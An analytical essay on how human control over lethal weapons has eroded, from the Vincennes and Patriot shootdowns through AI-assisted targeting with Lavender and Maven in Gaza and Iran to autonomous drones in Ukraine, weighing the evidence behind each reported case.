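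The navy disciplined nobody, and the secretary of defense, Frank Carlucci, withdrew even a mild censure of one officer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Carlucci promised better displays and psychological testing for operators. Crowe had suggested that the large screen should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A seven-year research project followed, and the navy redesigned parts of the Aegis displays. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting responsibility.

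The Vincennes case is fairly weak evidence that automation had taken control away from people. People identified the aircraft and decided to fire, and they had minutes to do so. The frigate Sides had no Aegis system but received the same data from the Vincennes. Its captain held his fire because the aircraft had not behaved like a fighter, though his decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship. The case is better evidence that a person with full authority to decide can still lack the time and information to decide well. The looser rules on opening fire probably mattered as much as the displays.

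### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq relied much more heavily on their computers. Their main task was to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. In March a Patriot classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile. The Tornado did not answer the IFF query, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. British investigators found that the US Army had based the classification criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the known threat in Iraq.

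On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F-18. Three airmen died in the two incidents. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery after its radar locked onto his aircraft.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, still judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Crews had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and had almost certainly hit every one. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles, so even a very low error rate was likely to result in deaths. The Army had set up a largely automatic procedure and trained its operators to trust the software, which made sense for a heavy missile attack but not for a few missiles among thousands of friendly flights.

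There had been plenty of earlier warnings. IFF had performed badly in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Bode and Watts also report near misses in the 1991 Gulf War, and say the Army knew Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft but kept saying that a technical fix was close. According to official figures from 1991, Patriot destroyed 79 percent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional inquiry put the true figure below 9 percent. Nevertheless, the Army was so confident in the automatic mode that it reduced its crews' training and experience.

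The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system. New rules also required Patriot crews to get specific permission from air force controllers before firing. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for years, complained that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. Crews received somewhat longer training, but it was much the same kind.

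These deaths led the Army to tighten human control, which shows that such control does not always weaken over time. But the Army did this mainly by requiring a second person's approval, and did much less to help crews recognise the computer's mistakes.

### The study by Bode and Watts

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated, to find out whether these accidents reflected a general pattern. The catalogue covers 11 short-range systems, 11 that defend a wider area, and six that intercept ballistic missiles. They chose systems to cover the main producers and the period since the 1970s. For each one they described the automated functions and upgrades. Where they could find the figures, they also recorded its response time and the number of targets it could handle at once, as rough indicators of human control. They then studied four systems involved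 in disasters: Aegis, Patriot, the Buk that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and the Tor-M1 that shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran in 2020.

Bode and Watts conclude that successive upgrades turned operators from active controllers into supervisors with a "minimal but impossibly complex" job. Operators have little to do while the machine works, but must notice within seconds when it fails. After accidents, armed forces adjusted displays and procedures but never reconsidered whether to keep automating. Bode and Watts argue that states therefore came to accept a low standard of control as normal without debating it.

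The first part of this conclusion has good support, including from the US Army's own researchers. The study offers weaker evidence of how common the problem is. Its sources are mostly sales material, official factsheets and press reports, which describe what a system can do, while the rules on when crews may use automatic mode are usually secret. The four detailed cases show how control fails, but because all four are disasters, they can't be used to estimate how often it works.

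The Tehran case also fits the argument poorly. Iran had just fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, and its air defence crews had been told to expect cruise missiles in return. The Tor-M1's crew could not reach their superiors and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar. They shot down an airliner, killing 176 people. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because airliners and cruise missiles fly too differently for the software to have confused them. If so, a person made the fatal mistake, and having a person in the loop did not prevent it.

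There is better evidence that people accepted the low standard. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". If even these campaigners did not object, hardly anyone else did. But the campaign gave reasons, including that such systems attack munitions rather than people, so it was making a considered exception.

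Demands for "meaningful human control" date from the 2010s, but since 1987 US law has forbidden ballistic missile defences to fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". At least one government had therefore set a standard for one kind of weapon before the accidents happened. Nobody ever defined an affirmative decision, and Hawley says that in practice "a warm body" at the control station is enough. The standard may have eroded, but there is no sign that the Army ever read the law more strictly, so it may have been weak from the start.

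### Drone strikes and the meaning of "imminent"

An armed drone of the 2000s had a remote pilot who watched the target through a camera and decided when to fire. Drone strikes show how a government can adopt a practice it used to condemn.

In a targeted killing, a state deliberately kills a person it has selected in advance and does not hold in custody. Bode notes that before September 2001 most governments, including the US government, publicly condemned the practice. In July 2001, when Israel was killing Palestinian militants in this way, the US ambassador to Israel, Martin Indyk, said his government opposed such killings and considered them extrajudicial. The attacks of 11 September changed US policy within months. In November 2002 a CIA drone killed six men in a car in Yemen, including a suspected al-Qaeda leader, and US drone strikes later spread to Pakistan and Somalia.

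The United States justified its programme as self-defence. On the traditional view, a state may strike before it has been attacked only if the attack is imminent, meaning about to happen. A 2011 Justice Department paper on killing American citizens who were senior al-Qaeda leaders said that a threat could be imminent without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future, because al-Qaeda was always planning attacks and the chance to strike might be brief. On this reading, officials could establish the threat mainly from a person's role in the group. The rule still required an imminent threat, but the meaning of "imminent" had broadened considerably, much as that of "military objective" had in the bombing of German cities. American officials also claimed a right to strike in countries whose governments were "unwilling or unable" to deal with a threat themselves.

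Bode names eight states that appear to carry out targeted killings regularly: the United States, Israel, Britain, Turkey, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Libya and the United Arab Emirates. She also lists Russia among the states that have openly or implicitly acknowledged such killings. Israel clearly did not copy the Americans, but Britain is one of the clearer cases of borrowing. In 2015 it announced that it had killed a British member of Islamic State in Syria, and cited self-defence.

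Pakistan objected most persistently, although some of its leaders had privately tolerated the strikes. In 2014 it sponsored a resolution on drones and international law in the UN Human Rights Council. The resolution passed despite opposition from the United States, Britain and France. Many other governments said nothing. Some lawyers interpret such silence as consent, while others deny that it can change the law. Bode takes the more cautious view that it only adds to the uncertainty. Approval was more common in 2011, when American commandos killed Osama bin Laden and the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, said that justice had been done.

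The old norm partly survived. In January 2020 an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, which caused much more controversy than most strikes on militants. Writing in 2023, Bode took this as a sign that the ban on assassinating state officials was still largely intact. The exception for suspected terrorists had become established in the countries that used it, and they faced few consequences for it.

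Scholars disagree about how much of this the drone caused. The political scientist James Igoe Walsh argues that politics drove the rise of both drones and targeted killing. Bode replies that politics and the drone cannot be separated as causes, because the promise of precise strikes at no risk to American troops made the policy attractive. *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* (Bode and Huelss, 2021) also links access to drones with looser interpretations of what counts as an imminent threat. Walsh seems right about the timing, since the technology had existed for some time before 2001. The first step was a sudden response to a shock, and only the later widening of the terms looks like gradual erosion.

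### Whether air defence is a precedent for attacks on people

The obvious reply to Bode and Watts is that shooting down a missile differs from killing a person. A missile can largely be identified by its speed and course, there is no civilian status to check, and a crew that hesitates may die. Whether a man on a street is a fighter depends on facts that radar cannot measure. A government that lets a machine fire at missiles has therefore not agreed to let one fire at people.

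This reply is mostly convincing, but the conditions are less narrow than it suggests. Air defences have destroyed several airliners. Some short-range naval guns can also fire at small boats, and Russia's state arms exporter advertises one, the AK-630M-2, for use against "enemy manpower" on shore. The advertisement does not show that the gun can do this in automatic mode, or that anyone has used it that way.

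A legal review or design document that cited Phalanx or Patriot to justify a weapon aimed at people would be stronger evidence of a precedent. So would a case in which an army had required its officers to examine each ground target, then gave them only a few seconds to veto an attack because its air defence crews already worked that way. If the designers of later weapons had never consulted air defence experience, the similarity would be a coincidence or the result of similar pressures for speed.

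So far, the link between automated air defences and later weapons is mostly rhetorical. An article in The Independent, for example, cites automated air defences to show that autonomy in weapons is not new, and presents AI as an extension of it. Some lawyers call short-range air defences the first wave of autonomous weapons, and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, the second. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that loitering munitions usually attack with human approval but may be able to attack without it. In 2016 Azerbaijan reportedly used one, the Israeli-made Harop, to hit a bus in Nagorno-Karabakh, killing seven people. The Harop can home in on radar by itself, but a bus has no radar, so an operator probably chose the target.

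A better-documented route from drone strikes to AI targeting runs through the work of analysts. Each strike depended on analysts who sorted through large amounts of video and other data, and the US Air Force could not easily supply enough of them. American intelligence also used machine learning to pick out possible suspects from phone records, in a programme called SKYNET. From 2017 the Defense Department's Project Maven applied AI to drone video. Unlike Phalanx, these programmes were built to find people and objects on the ground, which had been the analysts' job.

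## AI-recommended targets in Gaza and Iran, 2023 to 2026

By the time the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, Project Maven had grown from a tool for sorting drone video into the Maven Smart System, which commanders used to find targets and match weapons to them. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, call this "intention creep" and trace it to operators trying the software on new tasks. The change may have been less sharp than the phrase suggests, since Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, says the original project already looked for militant hideouts that American forces might attack.

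Israel had already used software in Gaza that reportedly proposed both buildings and people as targets. In both wars a person still formally approved each attack, so the software counts as decision support. The dispute is about how much that person checked before approving.

### From surveillance data to a proposed target

A decision-support system starts with data such as satellite images, drone video, radar signals and intercepted calls. It links records that seem to concern the same place or person, then searches them for patterns. It looks for rocket launchers by comparing new images with labelled pictures of launchers. It looks for fighters by comparing people's behaviour with that of known fighters and giving each person a score. Somebody sets a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a possible target. The connections behind a score can be weak. *The risks and inefficacies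 of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) warns that a program might flag a man because he went to the same school as a militant.

People can intervene at several points. Engineers choose the training data, and commanders choose the threshold for recommending a target. An analyst can examine the evidence on a particular name or site, and a commander then decides whether to attack after considering how many civilians might die. A government can therefore truthfully say that a person approves every strike even if the analyst's review has shrunk to almost nothing.

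### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

The main account of Israel's practice is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described a program called Gospel, which marked buildings that militants were thought to use, and another called Lavender, which marked people.

Lavender reportedly scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Before the war, the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and officers had to build a case against each one. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing, however junior, a target for such strikes. That created tens of thousands of potential targets, far more than analysts could investigate, so the army turned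 to Lavender. About two weeks into the war, after analysts had checked several hundred of its results by hand and found 90 percent of them correct, the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the evidence.

The Israeli military rejected most of this. It sent one reply to +972 Magazine and a longer one that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024).

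| Subject | The officers' account | The Israeli military's reply |
|---|---|---|
| People marked | Up to 37,000 suspected militants | Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of people to attack |
| Checking | About 20 seconds for a junior suspect, to confirm that the target was male | Analysts must examine every target independently |
| Errors | About 10 percent of those marked did not belong to the military wing | The army has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one |
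| Civilian deaths allowed | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior suspect, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander | Commanders assess each strike, and do not attack if the expected harm is excessive |

Some of these claims have more support than others. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000. Two described the limit on civilian deaths, but one put it at 15 and the other at 20. The 20-second figure, the detail commentators have repeated most, came from one senior officer describing his own routine.

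The list peaked at 37,000 names, and the article doesn't say how many of those people the army attacked. At 20 seconds each, ten officers could get through that many names in about 21 hours. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, the list included 3,700 people who were not in the military wing. The error rate came from one sample, and officers later lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, which probably raised the rate. The senior officer said that police and civil defence workers then began to appear among the targets. He said the most common mistake happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and checking that the target was male would not have caught it.

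The military's denial is weakest on whether such a system existed. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, an Israeli colonel who ran an army AI centre described a program that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants. He said the army had used it in the fighting of May 2021, and stressed that people made the final decisions. Claims about how officers used Lavender are harder to test. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems. The Israeli military had itself published information about Gospel. According to The Conversation, an earlier investigation said Gospel could generate targets "almost automatically".

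By April 2024 the army had reportedly stopped attacking junior suspects in this way. One officer said the practice had lasted only a week or two and ended mainly to save bombs. Others cited American pressure and the fact that most homes were already damaged or destroyed. Loosened limits can evidently tighten again during a war, though the reasons here had little to do with a renewed belief in careful checking.

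### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a system built by Palantir, put data from many sources on a single map. Commanders could use it to list radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers in order of importance, and it proposed units and weapons to attack them. After a strike, it could use the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. Maven had included Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, since late 2024. The US military later barred Anthropic over the company's limits on military use.

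American officials praised the speed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that commanders could now identify a target, plan an attack and order it "all from one system". Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI tools helped his officers decide "faster than the enemy can react".

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation at length, but it appeared in a partisan newsletter and its headline goes further than the findings. The Decoder reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which is a different measure from the number struck.

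A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but each target could have had more time because many people could work at once. Ten teams working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each target, and 42 teams would have had an hour. Outsiders don't know how many teams there were. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets by 8 April, after 38 days, so the average pace after the first day was about a third of the first day's.

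These averages are a poor measure of how carefully anyone checked the targets, because armed forces prepare many of them long before a war. Analysts could have spent a week studying an air base in 2024 and needed only a moment to confirm it in 2026. But a file that someone prepared carefully years ago may be out of date, so the date of each file's last comparison with a recent photograph would be more useful.

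According to Bloomberg, building and vetting lists of proposed targets once took staff hours, but with Maven it took minutes. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which also calls for a moratorium on AI-based targeting, argues that an army that chooses a faster method cannot then use lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. That seems right for an opening attack planned in advance, where the attacker largely sets the pace, but it is less clear for a strike on a mobile missile launcher that is about to fire.

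### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the death toll range from about 150 to 175, and at least 123 of the dead were children.

The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, across from a naval base. By 2017 new walls and entrances had separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, which still listed the site as military when the war began.

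President Donald Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame for the school strike. By 11 March a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, an official told Michigan Public (2026). Officials told the *New York Times* that new technology probably did not cause the mistake, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. But in September, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review had described to Bloomberg a series of preventable failures, including relying too much on AI.

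These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Some people let the database go out of date, and others trusted a fast process that depended on it. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that a programme to reduce civilian harm, formally set up in 2022, had 200 people, and that Central Command's team later shrank from ten to one. Bloomberg reports that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

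Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that people have missed. The addition suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that the company was to blame.

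Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the use of AI in the strike on a school in Iran had not crossed the company's red lines, according to the Russian state outlet RT (*Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*). The same month, The Next Web reported him as saying that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot had apparently not been decisive in choosing the target.

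The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Egypt Independent reports that lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command then held on to it. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) covers their public demand for the report in July.

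### How much of a deadly error belongs to the AI

American forces made similar mistakes before they had Maven. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of faulty intelligence. CIA director George Tenet later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin" (quoted by TRT World). In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) discusses Minab alongside two American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians in 2021.

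So a process without AI might have hit the school too. AI could still have made the mistake more likely by leaving less time for each target and by encouraging officers to assume that the software had checked the file. To settle the matter, investigators would need to learn from Maven's records for that day whether the system proposed the school or an officer took it from an existing list, what the system displayed about the site, and how long anyone looked at it.

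As a warning shot, Minab was clear about the harm and whose missiles had caused it, but unclear from the start about the part AI had played. Nine months later, anyone who wanted to blame or defend the software could find officials to quote.

AI was more clearly involved in another incident that spring. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military began planning a response before the error came to light. The mistake could have led to a clash with China, but nobody died, and the public didn't hear about it until September.

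### What experiments show about automation bias

Automation bias probably played a part in both wars. Laurent Gisel, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, said in an interview for *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) that people trust machines more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry. Soldiers at war often work under these conditions.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked 80 students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, the students using it noticed the problem about 59 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, its users followed it roughly two-thirds of the time, even though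 reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it, while people who knew a little tended to trust it too much. This excess trust levelled off among those who knew most. If officers behave the same way, a short course on a new system might leave them too trusting.

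Neither experiment used targeting officers, and nobody's life depended on the answers. The experiments show that automation bias exists, but we can't infer from them how strong it is in a command post.

The mistake at Minab resembles the first result from the flight simulator, since staff apparently took the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing was wrong. In Gaza, by contrast, officers said they had stopped checking the evidence because the army no longer required it, and they knew about the 10 percent error rate. Training officers to be more sceptical of computers would not have changed this policy of accepting errors.

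### Whether AI could spare civilians

Some people who used these systems defend them. The senior officer who described the 20-second check said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Software does not get tired or want revenge, and it can search more records than any analyst. Assaad and Dorsey criticize how armies have used AI but accept that it could reduce civilian harm under proper constraints.

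The published accuracy figures do not help this defence much. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon data in which human analysts identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, falling to less than 30 percent in bad conditions. Palantir has improved the software since, so these figures are a poor guide to 2026. A fairer test would compare analysts who use the software with analysts who don't. Nobody has published the error rate of the officers Lavender replaced.

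A more accurate system can still do more harm if it leads an army to attack more often. Suppose software cuts the share of mistaken attacks from 10 to 5 percent but lets the army attack three times as often. If the army used to make 100 attacks, it would now make 300, and the number of mistaken attacks would rise from 10 to 15.

Accuracy may also matter less than the rules about civilian deaths. One of the Israeli officers gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. If an army bombed 100 such houses and had the wrong man in ten of them, it would kill 1,010 civilians. Perfect identification would have spared the 110 people in those ten houses, but the other 900 would still have died in attacks that hit the intended target. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why the decision to allow 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior suspect probably did more harm than Lavender's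 mistakes. By comparison, a general told a defence magazine that the usual allowance for a low-level commander in the American campaign against Islamic State was zero.

A person still decides whether to strike, but how well that works as a safeguard depends on what the person knows. At Minab, a person reviewing the strike could have prevented it only if they had known about the school, and the relevant note was in another system. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September.

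The best argument for AI is that it could have found the note. A program that compared old target files with recent satellite images might well have flagged the playground, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) says the company now emphasises civilian protection. Whether the software helps will depend on whether commanders use the time it saves to examine doubtful targets or to attack more targets. They seem to have used it to attack more on the first day of the campaign against Iran.

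### Whether Iran followed from Gaza

The two wars look like successive steps when judged by timing. The Israeli army reportedly began to accept lists of names from software about two weeks into its war, while American commanders used software to produce and rank targets from the first day of theirs. The progression is less clear when judged by the five signs of erosion.

Compliance is hard to judge because both governments kept a person in the process and neither has published records of how long that person spent on each target. Reports describe both armies checking less than before. But nobody has reported that American officers spent 20 seconds on a target, so there is no evidence that their checks started out as brief as the Israelis' had become.

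The official justifications changed. Israel denied that AI identified anyone as a militant, which implied that letting it do so would be wrong, while American officials advertised what their software could do. Part of the difference comes from the targets, since it is easier to boast about finding radar stations than about finding men at home with their families. Israeli officers had also publicly praised their software before the war in Gaza.

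The written rules changed much less than the practice. The Israeli military said its legal policy on whom it could attack had stayed the same throughout the war, while its officers described a limit on civilian deaths that fell from 15 to five and rose again within weeks. In the United States, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

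More than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked about AI's role in choosing targets, and the UN regards the Minab strike as a war crime, according to heise online's *UN* (2026). Human Rights Watch said in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Most of this criticism concerned the children's deaths and the outdated intelligence, which any army would have to answer for with or without AI. Fewer critics treated the reduced checking as a breach in itself.

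There have been few visible penalties. The Pentagon has not announced any punishment over Minab, and Maven's role has grown. By September, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (quoted in Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

This is reasonable evidence that each army came to expect less human checking, and much weaker evidence that one learned this from the other. The Americans had been developing Maven for six years before the war in Gaza, and both armies wanted more targets than their analysts could supply. Britain had the same aim in 2025 when it tested ASGARD in Estonia, a targeting system that was supposed to cut the work from hours or days to minutes. It is therefore fairest to compare the Americans first with their own earlier practice. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had far less time to settle on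 targets in Iran than in past wars.

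## Drones that choose their own targets in the war in Ukraine

In Gaza and Iran, a person at least formally approved each attack. In Ukraine, both armies have started testing drones that choose the final target themselves, without a radio link that would let anyone approve or stop the attack. The change took about three years, and each step had a practical reason, usually that the enemy was jamming the link between the drone and its pilot.

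### What the pilot decides

A typical small attack drone carries a camera, and its pilot steers it by radio until it explodes. The pilot picks the target, watches it on a screen and can steer the drone away at the last second if a child comes into view. The pilot can do none of this if the enemy jams the signal. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, describes Ukraine's work on machine vision (software that interprets the camera's picture) as a response to drones losing contact with their pilots before reaching the target.

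With machine vision, the pilot still chooses the target, such as a truck, but software keeps the drone on it if the link fails. Russia began using such drones in 2023, and Ukraine showed its own in March 2024. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* attributes their use to heavy jamming. In May 2025, Russian developers announced serial production of a light attack drone, the Tyuvik. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports the developers' claim that it strikes by itself once an operator has chosen the target.

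The pilot makes the same decision as before but may have to make it earlier. Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and loses its link as soon as the pilot has marked a truck. The pilot loses control for the last 18 seconds if the truck is 500 metres away, and for three minutes if it is five kilometres away, in which time the truck could reach a village. The pilot is supposed to have determined whether the vehicle is civilian before the AI guidance takes over. A Ukrainian soldier named Illia, interviewed in AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), said he had seen the guidance lock onto a target "regardless of whether it's a civilian vehicle or not".

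A pilot can't mark a target when jamming keeps the pilot from seeing it, so the newest drones choose the target themselves. People set the area or the category of target before launch, but nobody sees the particular truck or person before the drone strikes. The drone has no link to its operator that could be jammed, which also means nobody can call it back.

Besides jamming, the danger to drone operators was a reason for this change. Russia reportedly formed a unit called Rubicon to find and kill Ukrainian operators. In RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said he wanted operators to work from any city in the country, with autonomy as the next stage. The operators' position was similar to that of submarine captains in 1915, when the rules required them to surface in front of armed ships. In both cases, the method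 that best let a person judge the target also put that person in danger.

But jamming did not make every step toward autonomy unavoidable, because an army can counter it and still leave the decision to the pilot. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect and which lets the pilot see and steer until impact. These drones are only a partial substitute for autonomous ones, because the cable limits where they can fly.

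Ukraine has automated more of the attack when the target is another drone. InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026) reports a combat test of an interceptor against the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Russia uses against Ukrainian cities. The operator selects a Shahed with one click, and the system handles the launch, pursuit and final approach. Fedorov said the system automated 95 percent of the process. This is close to the older practice in air defence.

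In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar, a military AI researcher who had worked in Ukraine's defence ministry, told GZERO Media that full autonomy was "really far from actual deployment" (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). She said that functions such as navigation and target recognition were still separate and needed a person to connect them. By January 2026, front-line units were increasingly using drones that completed the attack without human help, according to Charter 97's *AI Enters The Battlefield In Ukraine* (2026). Ukrainian officials say that in May 2026 Russia began testing drones that chose their own targets.

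### The test near Bakhmut in 2024

Bondar may not have known that Ukraine had reportedly already tried full autonomy. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made the test public on 10 June 2026, citing Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said that about two years earlier, Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator" mode, to find and attack anything in a given area. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). By his account, nobody could see the drones' camera feeds.

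Nobody watched the attack, so the deaths are inferred. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found, in Kokhanovskyy's words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Something else could have killed two soldiers on such a heavily contested part of the front. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in people believing that such drones work. But he described something his own government's rules appear to forbid, which makes his story somewhat more credible. The test probably took place, but the number of people it killed is much less certain.

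The result was also less impressive than his description. Ten drones hit perhaps three targets, so most seem to have missed or found nothing. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) notes that it is unclear how the drones compared with human pilots, and that such an attack takes careful planning and could kill friendly troops or civilians. One academic who spoke to New Scientist thought the test must have shown that keeping people involved was more effective. That would explain why the test was apparently never repeated, as would legal worries.

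Even on a stretch of front line with no civilians, the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Such a stretch may still look like the kind of narrow limit Wood has in mind when he defends autonomous weapons. AI Frontiers reports that Russia has sent wounded men back into combat, some of them on crutches. A pilot at least has the chance to take a soldier's surrender or wounds into account, which a drone with orders to attack everything cannot do.

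Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) argues that the report matters even if nobody can confirm it, because armed forces may start to adapt as soon as they think an enemy has such weapons. This is plausible, but the test can't have had much of this effect before June 2026, because hardly anyone outside Ukraine knew about it. Kokhanovskyy has meanwhile moved on to a battery of 64 interceptor drones, which needs people only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

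### The Zaporizhzhia petrol station

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine. It crashed into a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. The main account is by the *New York Times* reporter Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage told him that operators sent the drone to the petrol station, and that its software then chose what to hit there, most likely propane tanks.

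Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) lists the grounds for this conclusion, and they vary a good deal in strength:

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting | No pilot was steering by radio | A drone flying to stored coordinates would not need a radio link either |
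| They carried cameras and small Nvidia computers | The drones could probably recognise objects | Several types of Russian weapon contain the same computer |
| The computer's memory was not encrypted, and held terrain images and code for recognising targets such as propane tanks | The software was meant to choose a target at the end of the flight | Only Ukrainian officials and experts have described the code |

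The third finding matters most, because the first two would also fit a drone that navigated by camera to a fixed point. Nvidia confirmed that photographs taken by the *New York Times* showed one of its computers, a model that cost a few hundred dollars and that it does not sell in Russia. But the photographs were of parts from two other drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Bondar called the computer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. It is good evidence that a testing programme existed, but it does not establish what the software on the drone that killed the three people was doing just before it hit the wall.

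Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless, and no outside laboratory has published an examination of the code. Still, the separate findings are consistent with each other, and Ukrainian investigators had found similar wreckage before July. The drone probably had no pilot, and its software was probably meant to choose the final target. It is less clear whether the software had chosen one before the drone crashed.

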